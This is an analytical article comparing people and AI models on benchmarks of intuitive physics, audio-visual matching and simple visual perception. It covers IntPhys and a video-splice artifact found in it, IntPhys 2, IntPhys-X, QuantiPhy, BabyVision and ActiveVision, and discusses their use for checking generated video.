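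The paper reported that V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on solidity, collisions and objects that change colour. The researchers also chose the context length that gave the best score for each principle, because they wanted to measure the model's best performance. This choice may have raised the score on GRASP. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reported that the original V-JEPA scored 50.7% on GRASP with the context fixed at two frames throughout. But Garrido and colleagues had found only a minor loss with the same fixed context, so the two evaluations probably differ in other ways too.

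### A flaw in the videos

Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) revealed the flaw in IntPhys in an appendix to *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, a paper on a different subject. Emmanuel Dupoux, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped to create IntPhys and worked on the V-JEPA study.

Each impossible clip joins two renders, and each render has its own faint random grain, here one or two grey levels out of 255. The grain changes abruptly where the two renders join. Possible clips come from a single render and have no such break. When the violation happens behind a screen, the break comes seconds before the screen drops and reveals that something is wrong.

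To find out how much this reveals, Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a simple detector. It looks for the first frame where the twins differ and labels as impossible the clip whose static background changes more at that frame. It was right on all but 12 of the 6,480 pairs. In those 12, the twins are identical or differ only in the last four frames, which the models don't process.

They then repaired the benchmark. Wherever a pixel in an impossible clip was within three grey levels of the same pixel in its twin, they replaced it with the twin's pixel, so the grain no longer changed at the join. The repaired version, IntPhys v1.1, has the same pairs and scoring. The table shows the share of pairs each model got right in November 2026, from prediction error on video alone. The letter after V-JEPA's version number indicates size, from H (smallest) through g to G (largest). AVJ-WM is the team's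 own model, JEP-AV-L is its encoder, and AV-CDiT is a rival design they trained on similar data.

| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys v1.1 | v1.1: permanence | v1.1: shape | v1.1: continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-H | 87.3% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 52.6% | 83.4% |
| V-JEPA 2-g | 64.3% | 64.7% | 67.3% | 53.9% | 73.0% |
| V-JEPA 2.1-G | 92.4% | 64.6% | 58.4% | 61.8% | 73.6% |
| JEP-AV-L | 98.4% | 69.3% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 83.9% |
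| AV-CDiT | not given | 68.6% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 62.9% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 81.6% |

Most of the lead over chance disappears on the repaired clips. V-JEPA 2-H falls from 37 points above the 50% chance level to 19, and AVJ-WM falls from almost perfect to 70.8%, the best corrected score. V-JEPA 2.1-G beat V-JEPA 2-H on the original clips but does worse than it on the repaired ones. V-JEPA 2-g's score did not fall at all, so models seem to differ in how strongly the grain affects them. This may help explain some odd earlier results, such as those in *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), where V-JEPA 2-L scored 96.9% on IntPhys and the larger V-JEPA 2-H scored 88.5%.

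The repair could also have removed a little genuine evidence, such as the edge of a soft shadow, which would make the corrected scores slightly too low. Villar-Corrales and colleagues give no corrected score for the V-JEPA model that scored 98%, but it would be surprising if the problem hadn't affected that model too, given how much it affected its successors.

On IntPhys's private test set, the largest V-JEPA model made errors on 0.2% of pairs in which an object jumped from place to place behind a screen, while people recruited online made errors on 40%. In hindsight, this gap should have raised suspicion, because a model that does so much better than people at an everyday task may be relying on something they can't see. The comparison with untrained networks gave no sign of this, probably because a network has to learn that backgrounds stay the same before a change in the grain can raise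 its prediction error.

### Is the model surprised by the impossible event?

Even with clean clips, a high surprise score could come from something other than the violation. In the MIT conference poster *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tested this by transforming whole videos. A mirrored scene obeys the same physics as the original. A scene with falling or colliding objects becomes implausible when turned upside down or run backwards, though the overall amount and kind of motion stays the same. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise scores rose for upside-down and reversed clips but not for mirrored ones, as would be expected of a model that understood gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, they rose only for the mirrored clips.

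The lack of reaction to reversed clips may not show poor physical understanding, since the objects in some IntPhys scenes stand still and look the same in reverse. But no physical principle explains a reaction to mirroring. The splice doesn't obviously explain it either, because mirroring a clip doesn't add another splice.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, looked at where the prediction error occurs. For each pair of clips, they marked the first frame at which the important object looks different and the patches of the image where it differs. They then compared the usual score, averaged over the whole clip, with a score from the marked patches only. One V-JEPA model, part-way through training on footage from infants' head cameras, gave these results on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, another benchmark of possible and impossible events:

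| | Correct at the violation | Wrong at the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over the whole clip | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole clip | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. Of the 66 pairs that the model got right by the usual measure, 19 had no support at the place where the violation happened. The model was weak, scoring below chance on both measures, and by the end of its training the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs. But the problem also appears in another model. On Physical Concepts clips about continuity, the model that Su and colleagues trained on children's head-camera footage scored about 80% over the whole clip but 54% at the violation. An older and larger V-JEPA model scored slightly higher at the violation, at about 73%, than over the whole clip, at about 68%.

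In one IntPhys example, three of the models had a larger error at the crucial spot in the possible clip than in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suspect that this is because only the possible clip had a moving object there. If they are right, a model could also have a lower surprise score when the mug vanishes than when it slides out from behind the box, because an empty table is easier to predict in detail than a moving mug. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a similar case in which V-JEPA's surprise score was no higher when a hidden ball failed to reappear than when it came back.

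Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, built a test that separates whether a movement is physically possible from how hard it is to predict. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or a matching opening, then either stops at that height or continues to fall. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and continuing to fall is possible only through the opening. Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2-G had a higher average prediction error for stopping in both cases, which shows that stopping was harder for the model to predict whether or not it was possible. A test with only the opening would have looked like good evidence that the model expects unsupported objects to fall.

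### Judging a clip without its twin

A reviewer who checks a generated video has no matching video of physically possible events to compare it with. An AI checker without one has to flag any clip whose surprise score exceeds a threshold, but a busy, normal scene can easily score higher than a simple, impossible one.

The V-JEPA paper includes results for single clips. If one takes a random possible clip and a random impossible clip about object permanence, the largest model's average surprise ranks them wrongly 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for matched pairs. Using the highest surprise in each clip instead of the average reduces the single-clip error rate to 19%, slightly better than the 24% for people. These results come from the original clips, before the flaw was known, so the splice may have helped here as well.

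Hristov and colleagues chose a threshold on one set of their falling-ball scenes and applied it to new ones. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip of a ball coming to rest on a solid platform. Overall accuracy was 53.9%, with possible and impossible clips weighted equally, which implies that it caught about 77% of the impossible ones. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.24, where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart. This model and threshold could not serve as an AI checker, though the scenes were all of one kind, and a different model or a better rule might do much better.

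A surprise score should count as evidence of physical knowledge only if a crude detector that does not represent objects fails on the same clips. The model's prediction error should rise where and when the violation becomes visible, and it should be higher when a movement is impossible in one scene than when the same movement is possible in another. Researchers should also fix settings such as the context length before they see the test results. For use in oversight, a single threshold must also work on new clips without too many false alarms. None of the models here has passed all of these tests.

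### What the corrected scores still show

The models still show some learning after the correction. With 6,480 pairs, guessing would almost always score within 1.2 points of 50%, so 69% or 71% can't be luck. The evidence is clearest for continuity, where three models get more than 80% of the repaired pairs right. On permanence, the best model gets 72%. On shape, V-JEPA 2-H is barely above chance, though AV-CDiT reaches 73%.

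InfLevel provides independent support because its main part is real footage from an infant research laboratory. *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* (Weihs, Yuile and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark and reported that ten video systems were at or near chance on all three of its principles (continuity, solidity and gravity). By November 2026, V-JEPA 2.1-G had scored 80.6% on the continuity clips, in which an object may appear or vanish under a cover. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that every model they tested was still at chance on solidity and gravity.

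Those two failures are partly due to limited memory. The solidity and gravity tests begin with a separate clip that shows, for example, whether a container is open or closed at the bottom, and the V-JEPA models of 2025 could process only three or four seconds at a time. Garrido and colleagues tried to work around this by relabelling the clips as if every cup had a bottom. V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of untrained networks, which suggests that the relabelled clips also contain a shortcut. Ai2, the research institute that hosts InfLevel, warns that models can score well on such tightly controlled videos by using heuristics. It reports that adults get nearly everything right.

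Prediction error can also underestimate a model, because a model can contain information that its surprise score doesn't reflect. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, left several video models unchanged and trained small classifiers to read physical plausibility from their internal representations. The classifier for VideoMAE, which is from the same pixel-predicting family that was close to chance in the 2025 study, ranked both possible clips above both impossible ones in 73.9% of IntPhys 2 scenes, where guessing would give about 17%. But the classifier may have learned some of the task during its own training, which is why InfLevel's creators forbid training on their clips.

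The claim that physical expectations need not be built in therefore holds only in a weaker form. Models with no built-in concept of an object have learned, from video alone, something about how objects persist and move along connected paths. This doesn't show that learning from video is enough to produce all the expectations infants have, and the models' prediction errors still don't reflect solidity, the principle that one object can't pass through another.

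People are unlikely to have noticed the grain, so their results on the original IntPhys pairs can be roughly compared with the corrected model scores. People were right on about 88% of pairs for permanence, 86% for shape and 70% for continuity, while the best corrected model scores are 72%, 73% and 84%. The scoring methods differ slightly, and online workers may not have tried very hard. Still, people seem to have a clear lead when an object vanishes or changes shape, but not when it jumps from one place to another. Overseers could also use current multimodal models as checkers, which don't rely on prediction error and do much better than these models on IntPhys 2.

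## Which physical impossibilities do people catch and models miss?

A team that wants an AI checker for generated video would probably use a multimodal model, a language model that also takes images, video or sound, and could ask it whether the events in a clip are possible. *IntPhys 2*, a June 2025 paper by Meta researchers, put that question to people and models about the same clips. People were right nearly every time, and the models did little better than chance.

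### Four kinds of impossible event

Each scene in the benchmark tests one of four principles: permanence, continuity, solidity or immutability. The first three also appear in the earlier benchmarks. Immutability means that objects keep their shape and structure.

Each scene consists of four clips, two possible and two impossible. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path. In the possible clips, the ball hits a brick and changes course, or rolls straight on when there is no brick. In the impossible clips, it passes through the brick or changes course with nothing in its way. A viewer therefore needs to consider both the brick and the ball's path to tell whether a clip is possible. In every scene, an object also blocks part of the action from view, or the camera turns away and then back, as a person's head would.

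Three people rated each of the 1,416 clips on a scale from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible), and the majority decided the verdict. The clips last about ten seconds, and nobody rated more than 96 of them. The raters first watched ten clips in which nothing impossible happened, to get used to the look of the simulator.

On the main set of 1,012 clips, people were right 96.4% of the time. The best model, V-JEPA 2-H, scored 57.5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53.8%. Meta keeps the answers to another 344 clips private. These clips have moving cameras, realistic objects and distracting details. People scored 92.4% on them, and V-JEPA 2-H scored 56.4%.

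The researchers set up the comparison in the models' favor. They ran most models about a dozen times with different settings, reported each one's best run, and told the multimodal models to ignore the quality of the simulation. A shortage of frames doesn't explain the models' failure. Gemini's interface sampled only one frame per second, so the researchers stretched the clips to have it sample more, but most models did worse with more frames.

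The published breakdown by principle also dates from June 2025. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on the main set and, of the eight models, shows only the best one for each principle.

| Principle | People, fixed camera | Best model, fixed camera | People, moving camera | Best model, moving camera | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 96.2% | 56.7% | 95.2% | 59.6% | 38 points |
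| Permanence | 100% | 64.4% | 99.3% | 67.6% | 34 points |
| Immutability | 97.1% | 59.6% | 90.4% | 64.0% | 32 points |
| Continuity | 99.0% | 65.4% | 94.4% | 75.0% | 27 points |

The order is tentative. The percentages imply that each score is based on only about 100 to 190 clips, so luck could move a model's score by seven to ten points, and picking the best of eight models inflates the score. But video models also did no better than chance on solidity in InfLevel's real footage, so results from two benchmarks with different clips agree on solidity.

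People did worst when an object changed while off camera. Noticing the change requires remembering what the object looked like, whereas a missing object leaves an obvious gap in the scene. Infants show a similar pattern, in that they expect an object to persist well before they expect it to remain the same kind of thing.

### How far have models come since 2025?

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, tests frontier models itself and publishes the results on its AI Dashboard. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, which introduced the dashboard in late 2025, lists intuitive physics as one of five abilities in the dashboard's vision index. Unconfirmed 2026 scores attributed to the dashboard put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 77.4% and Google's Gemini-4 Argon at 74.6% on IntPhys 2. The newsletter does not specify a physics benchmark, split or scoring rule.

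A score of 77.4% would be 19 points behind people on the main set but 15 points behind on the held-out clips, which people find harder. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, run by the research group that made the benchmark, uses only the held-out clips, so its scores should be compared with the human score of 92.4%, not 96.4%. It also matters whether a score comes from one run or the best of a dozen, and whether the model judged each clip alone or compared it with its twin.

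The human scores need an adjustment too, because they come from a vote among three people and most teams would have one reviewer per video. If each rater is right with probability p and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

A majority score of 96.4% then corresponds to about 89% for one person, and 92.4% to about 83%. One reviewer's lead over a model at 77.4% could be as small as 11 points on the main set and 6 on the held-out set. If the raters tended to misjudge the same clips, one person would be about as accurate as the majority of three, and the lead would be closer to the 15 to 19 points above.

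None of these leads is yet an edge in the strict sense, because accuracy combines hits with false alarms. Higher scores also need a check for shortcuts, which are cues that give the right answer without the ability being tested. The 2025 models scored near chance, so they can't have gained much from a shortcut, but a model at 77% might have found one, as models did with the splice in the original IntPhys.

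### Does the sound fit the picture?

Silent clips can't contain mismatches between sound and image, such as a metal pan that lands with the thud of a wooden board, or a drummer who strikes twice while three beats sound. Villar-Corrales and colleagues built IntPhys-X, released in November 2026, to test whether models notice such mismatches.

Each item presents either a sound or a silent video, and the viewer picks which of two options in the other medium comes from the same event. The options come from a minimal pair, two clips that differ in one property, such as one with two drum strikes and one with three. Five scenarios cover the number of events, their timing, the size of an object, its material and the location of the sound. Each scenario has 5,000 synthetic items, and all but location also have 1,000 items from real recordings. At least 100 people took part in each scenario, giving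 at least 1,250 answers.

People averaged 94.8% on these scenarios and Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. JEP-AV-L, the team's own much smaller encoder, did about as well as Argon, at 65.5%. The table shows accuracy in November 2026, with people watching at both the full 30 frames per second and 2 frames per second.

| Property and clips | People, 30 frames | People, 2 frames | Gemini-4 Argon | Best model |
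|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, synthetic | 98.7% | 88.1% | 55.8% | 74.2% (JEP-AV-L) |
| Number, real | 99.3% | 88.8% | 78.2% | 80.7% (AVJ-WM) |
| Timing, synthetic | 95.0% | 72.1% | 55.2% | 83.7% (JEP-AV-L) |
| Timing, real | 94.5% | 83.8% | 76.2% | 88.2% (AVJ-WM) |
| Size, synthetic | 89.9% | 87.2% | 65.8% | 65.8% (Argon) |
| Size, real | 91.3% | 89.0% | 69.5% | 69.5% (Argon) |
| Material, synthetic | 96.6% | 95.4% | 58.5% | 58.5% (Argon) |
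| Material, real | 93.5% | 91.7% | 79.0% | 79.0% (Argon) |
| Location, synthetic | 94.5% | 92.7% | 49.9% | 52.6% (M-JEPA-B) |

Some of the models receive fewer than five frames per second, which probably explains part of their trouble with timing. People have the same trouble at two frames per second, but they still got 95.4% on material and 92.7% on location in the synthetic clips, so frame rate explains very little of the gap between people and models on those two.

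The gap is largest for sound location, and it may also have the most ordinary explanation. People locate a sound largely by comparing what reaches each ear, but models that accept only one audio channel received only the right channel. For those models, chance performance may reflect missing input more than missing knowledge, and a team could fix the input without teaching a model any physics.

### Recall or inference?

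Argon's score on material falls from 79.0% on real recordings to 58.5% on synthetic clips. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that the model recognises an object and recalls how such things usually sound, without working out the material from the clip's images and sound. That is often enough for real recordings, where a wine glass, for example, can be expected to clink. The synthetic pairs differ only in material, so recognising the object no longer helps. People do slightly better on the synthetic clips than on the real ones.

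Recall is a plausible explanation, but the other scenarios suggest that it can't be the only one. Argon's score falls by about as much on number (78.2% to 55.8%) and on timing (76.2% to 55.2%), and nobody can recall how many times a particular drummer struck the drum. On size, where recall ought to help, its score falls by less than four points. Something else about the synthetic clips seems to make them hard for models, perhaps that they look and sound unlike the training data. AVJ-WM, which Villar-Corrales and colleagues trained on ordinary video, also does well on real timing but falls below chance on synthetic timing. Real recordings of, say, a wooden and a metal block with the same shape and paint would test recall better.

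If recall does play a large part, it matters for oversight, because an AI checker that relies on it would accept a soundtrack that suits the type of object even when the object on screen is visibly made of a different material. The checker would also do best on familiar scenes, where errors are easiest to find anyway.

### Following a hidden ball

IntPhys-X also has three games in which viewers must learn from examples which unfamiliar sound goes with which action, then use the sounds to work out what happened.

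In Simon, players match a sequence of sounds to a sequence of coloured lights. People score 90.3% and Argon scores 66.1%. A player can solve an item by finding one light that doesn't fit, and in about half the items Argon's output described checking only the step where the two options differ.

In Random Walk, sounds indicate how characters move on a grid, and the viewer picks their final positions. People score 84.7% and Argon 60.9%. The order of the moves doesn't affect the final position, so counting the moves in each direction is enough. When the prompt hinted at this, Argon reached 75.7%.

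Counting swaps isn't enough to solve 3-Cups, a version of the shell game in which sounds indicate how three cups move while one hides a ball, because the order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts under the left cup, swapping left with middle and then middle with right puts it on the right. The same two swaps in the opposite order put it in the middle. People score 84.4%, while no model beats chance. Argon scores 50.8%, and the best model score is 51.2%.

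Villar-Corrales and colleagues conclude that models can't yet simulate how a scene unfolds across sight and sound. The results are consistent with that, but also with a simpler explanation: the models may have trouble recognizing which sound means which swap. A current language model could presumably follow a written list of swaps. Argon's modest score on Simon, which requires little more than recognizing sounds, suggests that it often misidentifies them, and in 3-Cups one misidentified swap can put the ball under the wrong cup. Giving the models the same items with the swaps in words would show which explanation is right. If they then succeeded, the human lead would depend on perception, and better audio input might remove it quickly.

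### Which way, how fast and why

People are much better at predicting what will happen in a physical scene than how fast it will happen. Epoch AI's *VPCT* consists of 100 diagrams in which a ball rolls down a series of ramps into one of several buckets, and three volunteers each picked the right bucket every time. When people have to quantify a movement, their lead over models almost disappears.

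Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *QuantiPhy*, tested this with 3,355 questions about 569 videos. Each question supplies one real measurement, for instance that the billiard balls are 57.4 mm across, and then requires another, such as the speed of the orange ball after one second. To answer, a viewer compares the ball's width on screen with its real width, which gives a scale, and applies the scale to the distance the ball travels on screen:

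real speed = (real width ÷ width on screen) × speed on screen

Each answer is checked against ten error limits, from 50% down to 5%, and earns 10% for each limit it stays within, so an estimate that is 12% off scores 80%. People averaged 55.6%, and the best model, ChatGPT-5.1 from November 2025, averaged 53.1%. In scenes with movement in depth where the given measurement was a speed or an acceleration, the model scored slightly higher than people, 58.3% to 57.9%. The newest model in the comparison is a year old, so people may well have no lead left on this task.

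The model's score overstates how well it used the video and the given measurement. On a subset of questions, ChatGPT-5.1 scored 56.1 with the video and 39.0 without it. An earlier model, ChatGPT-5, did better without the video (50.8) than with it (34.2). When Li and colleagues rescaled the given measurement to an unrealistic value, ChatGPT-5.1's score dropped to 15.4. Most models kept giving answers typical of the real world, although correct arithmetic would have produced different ones.

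For falling objects, ChatGPT-5.1 often gave a figure close to the standard acceleration due to gravity, even when the object on screen was moving differently. A checker that relied on this prior could pass a video in which a dropped cup falls at half the normal rate, because it would report the normal rate. Li and colleagues also count it as a failure that ChatGPT-5.1 accepted a car length of 5,670 metres and used it in its calculations. That seems harsh, since the question told the model to use the figure, but a person would probably have queried it.

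Other tests concern causes. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a benchmark of photographs and paintings that the AI company built with Scale AI. One photograph shows horses pulling a plough, and the question is whether the chains are bearing the plough's weight. The chains are taut, so the answer is yes. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said on all three attempts that the chains hung slack. They also said every time that two more books would not fit on a shelf with visible gaps. Elorian chose these examples for display, so they don't measure how often models fail, but they show that the best models of October 2026 could still misread whether one thing was pulling on another.

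Two other benchmarks on the Meta FAIR leaderboard cover similar ground. Minimal Video Pairs matches nearly identical videos that have opposite answers to the same question. A model that relies on the wording, or on anything else the two videos share, will give the same answer twice and get one wrong. This helps guard against the kind of recall that may have helped Argon. CausalVQA uses real-world scenes, with questions about what is happening, what will happen next, what would have happened otherwise and how to reach a goal. Most of these questions require foresight, which a reviewer of a finished video needs less than the ability to notice that something has gone wrong. A human lead on CausalVQA would therefore be weaker evidence of an edge in catching impossible events than an equal lead on IntPhys 2.

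### Ranking the gaps

The table ranks types of error by how far the best model trails people, using the latest confirmed scores. Where IntPhys-X has both synthetic and real clips, the ranking uses the synthetic ones, because their pairs isolate the property more strictly. The figures for objects that vanish, change shape or jump come from the repaired IntPhys clips. Only models that rely on prediction error have scores on those clips, and these models could compare each clip with the other clip in its pair.

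| Error | Gap in percentage points | Test and date | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound comes from the wrong place | 42 | IntPhys-X, November 2026 | Some models hear one channel |
| Object sounds like the wrong material | 38 (15 on real clips) | IntPhys-X, November 2026 | Much smaller in familiar scenes |
| One solid thing passes through another | 38 | IntPhys 2, June 2025 | Models are old |
| Hidden object ends up in the wrong place after several moves | 33 | IntPhys-X, November 2026 | Models may mishear the moves |
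| Wrong number of sounds for the events shown | 25 (19 on real clips) | IntPhys-X, November 2026 | Partly due to frame rate |
| Object sounds too large or too small | 24 (22 on real clips) | IntPhys-X, November 2026 | People are less sure here too |
| Object vanishes or appears | 16 (34 on IntPhys 2 in June 2025) | IntPhys v1.1, November 2026 | No multimodal models tested |
| Object changes shape | 13 (32 on IntPhys 2 in June 2025) | IntPhys v1.1, November 2026 | No multimodal models tested |
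| Sound and picture are out of step | 11 (6 on real clips) | IntPhys-X, November 2026 | Depends on frame rate |
| Speed or size is wrong by a moderate amount | 3 | QuantiPhy, November 2025 | Probably gone by now |
| Object jumps from place to place | −14 (27 on IntPhys 2 in June 2025) | IntPhys v1.1, November 2026 | The two tests disagree |

The results on jumps disagree largely because human accuracy differed. People caught only about 70% of jumps in the sparse scenes of the original IntPhys but at least 94% in the richer scenes of IntPhys 2, where the raters had also seen ten normal clips first. Generated video looks more like IntPhys 2, so people are probably better at catching jumps in practice than the bottom ranking for jumps suggests.

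Solidity's placement is the most likely to be out of date. If the unconfirmed 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra is right, models have improved a great deal on IntPhys 2 as a whole, but the average doesn't show which principles they improved on. On the main set, a model could reach that score with no progress on solidity if it scored about 85% on the other three principles.

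## Do people still perceive simple scenes more reliably than models?

A viewer has to see where a ball and a brick are before noticing that the ball has rolled through the brick. A checker needs the same basic perception to find a bar in a chart that doesn't match its label, a wire in a diagram that runs to the wrong terminal, or a box on a screen that an AI agent left unticked. In January 2026, people were far better at this than any model. By July, models that could write their own image-processing code had come close to people on one benchmark, but the best of them solved only half of another.

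### A benchmark built from children's puzzles

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 picture puzzles of 22 types, modelled on textbooks for children under 12 and on standard tests of visual development. They dropped images that contained much text or required cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs at its highest reasoning effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

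The gap varied widely by puzzle type. The table shows the best score by any of the models on each type in January 2026. Judging from the percentages, most types have only about 10 to 35 puzzles, so the individual figures are rough.

| Puzzle | Adults | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Follow tangled lines to their ends | 89.5% | 31.6% |
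| Find two identical figures | 80.0% | 26.5% |
| Follow a route on a metro map | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Count copies of a pattern | 92.7% | 61.4% |
| Continue a pattern of rotations | 100% | 70.0% |

In one line puzzle, three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini's output described each route in words and swapped two endpoints, apparently because it changed lines at a crossing. Chen and colleagues think that models compress shapes into language and lose details that words can't express. That may be part of the reason, but the same paper has some evidence against it. Three image generators, which could draw the answer instead of describing it, were given similar puzzles, and none solved any maze or line puzzle.

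Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 at one school, with 20 children in each age group. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a gap of only about four puzzles.

### How much of the gain comes from the tool?

Scores then rose quickly. In June 2026, the aggregator LLM Stats listed Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 68.5%, without stating whether the model had used tools. In July, Moonshot announced its K3 model and reported scores for models with a Python tool (Kimi, 2026): 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for K3.

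With a Python tool, a model can write and run short programs as it works on a question, for instance to enlarge part of a picture, pick out all the pixels of one colour or count separate regions. Moonshot's table gives BabyVision scores only with the tool, so it doesn't show how well the models perform without it. The table gives scores with and without Python for four other tests. For example, Python raised Fable 5's score from 88.9% to 93.5% on CharXiv, which asks about scientific charts, and from 23% to 46% on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles where one correct answer in five attempts counts as success.

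*ResVision* (2026), published in December, separates perception from tool use more clearly. It tested K3 and three other Chinese models on BabyVision under three conditions: with the picture as given, with the option to crop and zoom, and with the paper's own method, which enlarges the whole picture and shows each close-up beside the full view. The table gives the four models' average scores alongside the adult scores from January.

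| Category | Picture as given | Crop and zoom | ResVision method | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine differences | 42% | 53% | 78% | 92% |
| Patterns | 64% | 72% | 90% | 98% |
| Spatial relations | 40% | 50% | 68% | 95% |
| Tracking lines and paths | 40% | 42% | 51% | 95% |

A large part of the gap on fine differences and patterns therefore came from how the models encode pictures. A model cuts a picture into squares and turns each one into a visual token, a list of numbers that summarises the square. In the Qwen model that the paper examined, the squares are 32 pixels wide, and the tokens blur any pattern that repeats more often than about every 42 pixels. In one photograph of a shoe with four white stripes, the stripes cover two tokens at the original size, and the model counts three stripes. When the picture is four times the size, the stripes cover eight tokens and the model counts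 all four.

Counting has a second weakness that blur doesn't explain. The researchers placed between 6 and 20 clear shapes in a strip ten tokens long. A simple classifier could read the right number from the tokens every time. The model was right at least 93% of the time with fewer than ten shapes, 27% of the time with exactly ten, and never with more. As it counts, its attention moves along by roughly one token per number, and it seems to get stuck when several shapes share a token. The tokens contain the right number, but the part of the model that produces the answer can't use it. Enlarging the picture spreads the shapes over more tokens, which is an easy fix if the cause is the same in other models.

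Without such help, models still count unreliably. Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3*, a comparison the computer vision company updated in November 2026, scores Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.6% on counting and K3 at 46.0%. These runs took about ten seconds and cost one cent or less per image, so they probably involved little or no code.

A closer look hardly helps with tracking, and a model can score well overall while still tracking poorly. The published percentages imply that 83 of BabyVision's 388 puzzles are about tracking. Fable 5 could score 90.5% and still fail 44% of these, if it got everything else right. Moonshot gives no breakdown by puzzle type. The puzzles have been public since January, so later models may have trained on them or on similar ones.

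### Pictures that one look can't solve

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., July 2026) introduced a harder benchmark, ActiveVision. Its 17 tasks require the viewer to look back at the picture repeatedly to count scattered objects, follow a connected path or compare shapes in different places. For each item, a program draws random curves, dots or regions, so the right answer is known exactly. An image generator then makes the drawing look like a photograph, turning tangled loops into ropes on driftwood and chains of arrows into stones linked by footprints. The shapes and positions are too irregular for a short description to contain the answer.

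Three people solved an average of 96.1% of the 85 items, taking about 34 seconds per item. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The table compares the three models that have scores both here and in Moonshot's table. The last column shows the models' scores when they ran as coding agents that could write and run their own vision code.

| | BabyVision with Python | ActiveVision, no tools | ActiveVision with code |
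|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| People, no tools | 94.1% | 96.1% | |

With only 85 items, the order of the models means little, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be luck. People agreed with the answer key almost every time, so the image generator can't have spoiled many of the answers. Longer reasoning helped the models little. Going from GPT-5.5's lowest effort setting to its highest raised the cost nearly a hundredfold and accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. GPT-5.5 also scored 2.4% when it wasn't given the picture.

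An answer counts only if it is entirely right, which is harsh when the answer is a list of ten labels. But on the three tasks that ask for an ordered list, the models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, not just at the last label, and none of the 18 runs across five models completed a single path. When the models counted, their answers fell further below the true number as that number rose.

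Two of the comparison tasks come close to measuring an edge, because Zhang and colleagues give both rates it depends on. The models had to name which panels differed between two pictures, and no run caught more than 27% of the real differences. Fable 5's best-balanced run caught 23% and wrongly flagged 6% of the identical panels. GPT-5.5 at its three highest settings answered "none" almost every time and caught nothing. People named exactly the right panels in 27 of 30 attempts. Zhang and colleagues don't give people's hit rate on individual panels, but it must have been high, and their edge over the models without tools was probably more than 60 percentage points.

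### Why vision code helped only halfway

Code raised Fable 5's score from 3 correct items to 43. It helped most with comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure how well it fits elsewhere. The three agents scored between 43% and 66% on those items. On the 25 items that involve following a path, GPT-5.5 solved one, Opus 4.8 three and Fable 5 ten. None of the agents ever counted the tangled loops correctly.

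Standard vision code uses simple rules, such as treating every pixel darker than some level as part of a line. This works on a clean drawing but fails on a realistic surface. In one item, strands run across cobblestones, and the cracks between the stones caused the program GPT-5.5 wrote to find only 56 of the 68 junctions and 67 of the 77 strands. GPT-5.5 then applied a correct formula to these wrong counts (67 − 56 + 1) and answered that there were 12 enclosed regions instead of 10.

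The agents also failed to notice when their code had gone wrong. An agent has to see fairly well to know when it can trust its code. In a hedge maze, one program mistook a shadowed piece of hedge for open path and drew a route through it. The agent looked at the route, declared that it never crossed a hedge, and submitted it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a glance at the picture would have exposed the mistake.

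This probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. BabyVision consists largely of clean drawings that simple code can analyze, while ActiveVision was designed to be hard for such code. Photographs, scans and most generated images are closer to ActiveVision in this respect, and charts, diagrams and screenshots are closer to BabyVision. The ActiveVision scores are from July, though, and newer models may do considerably better.

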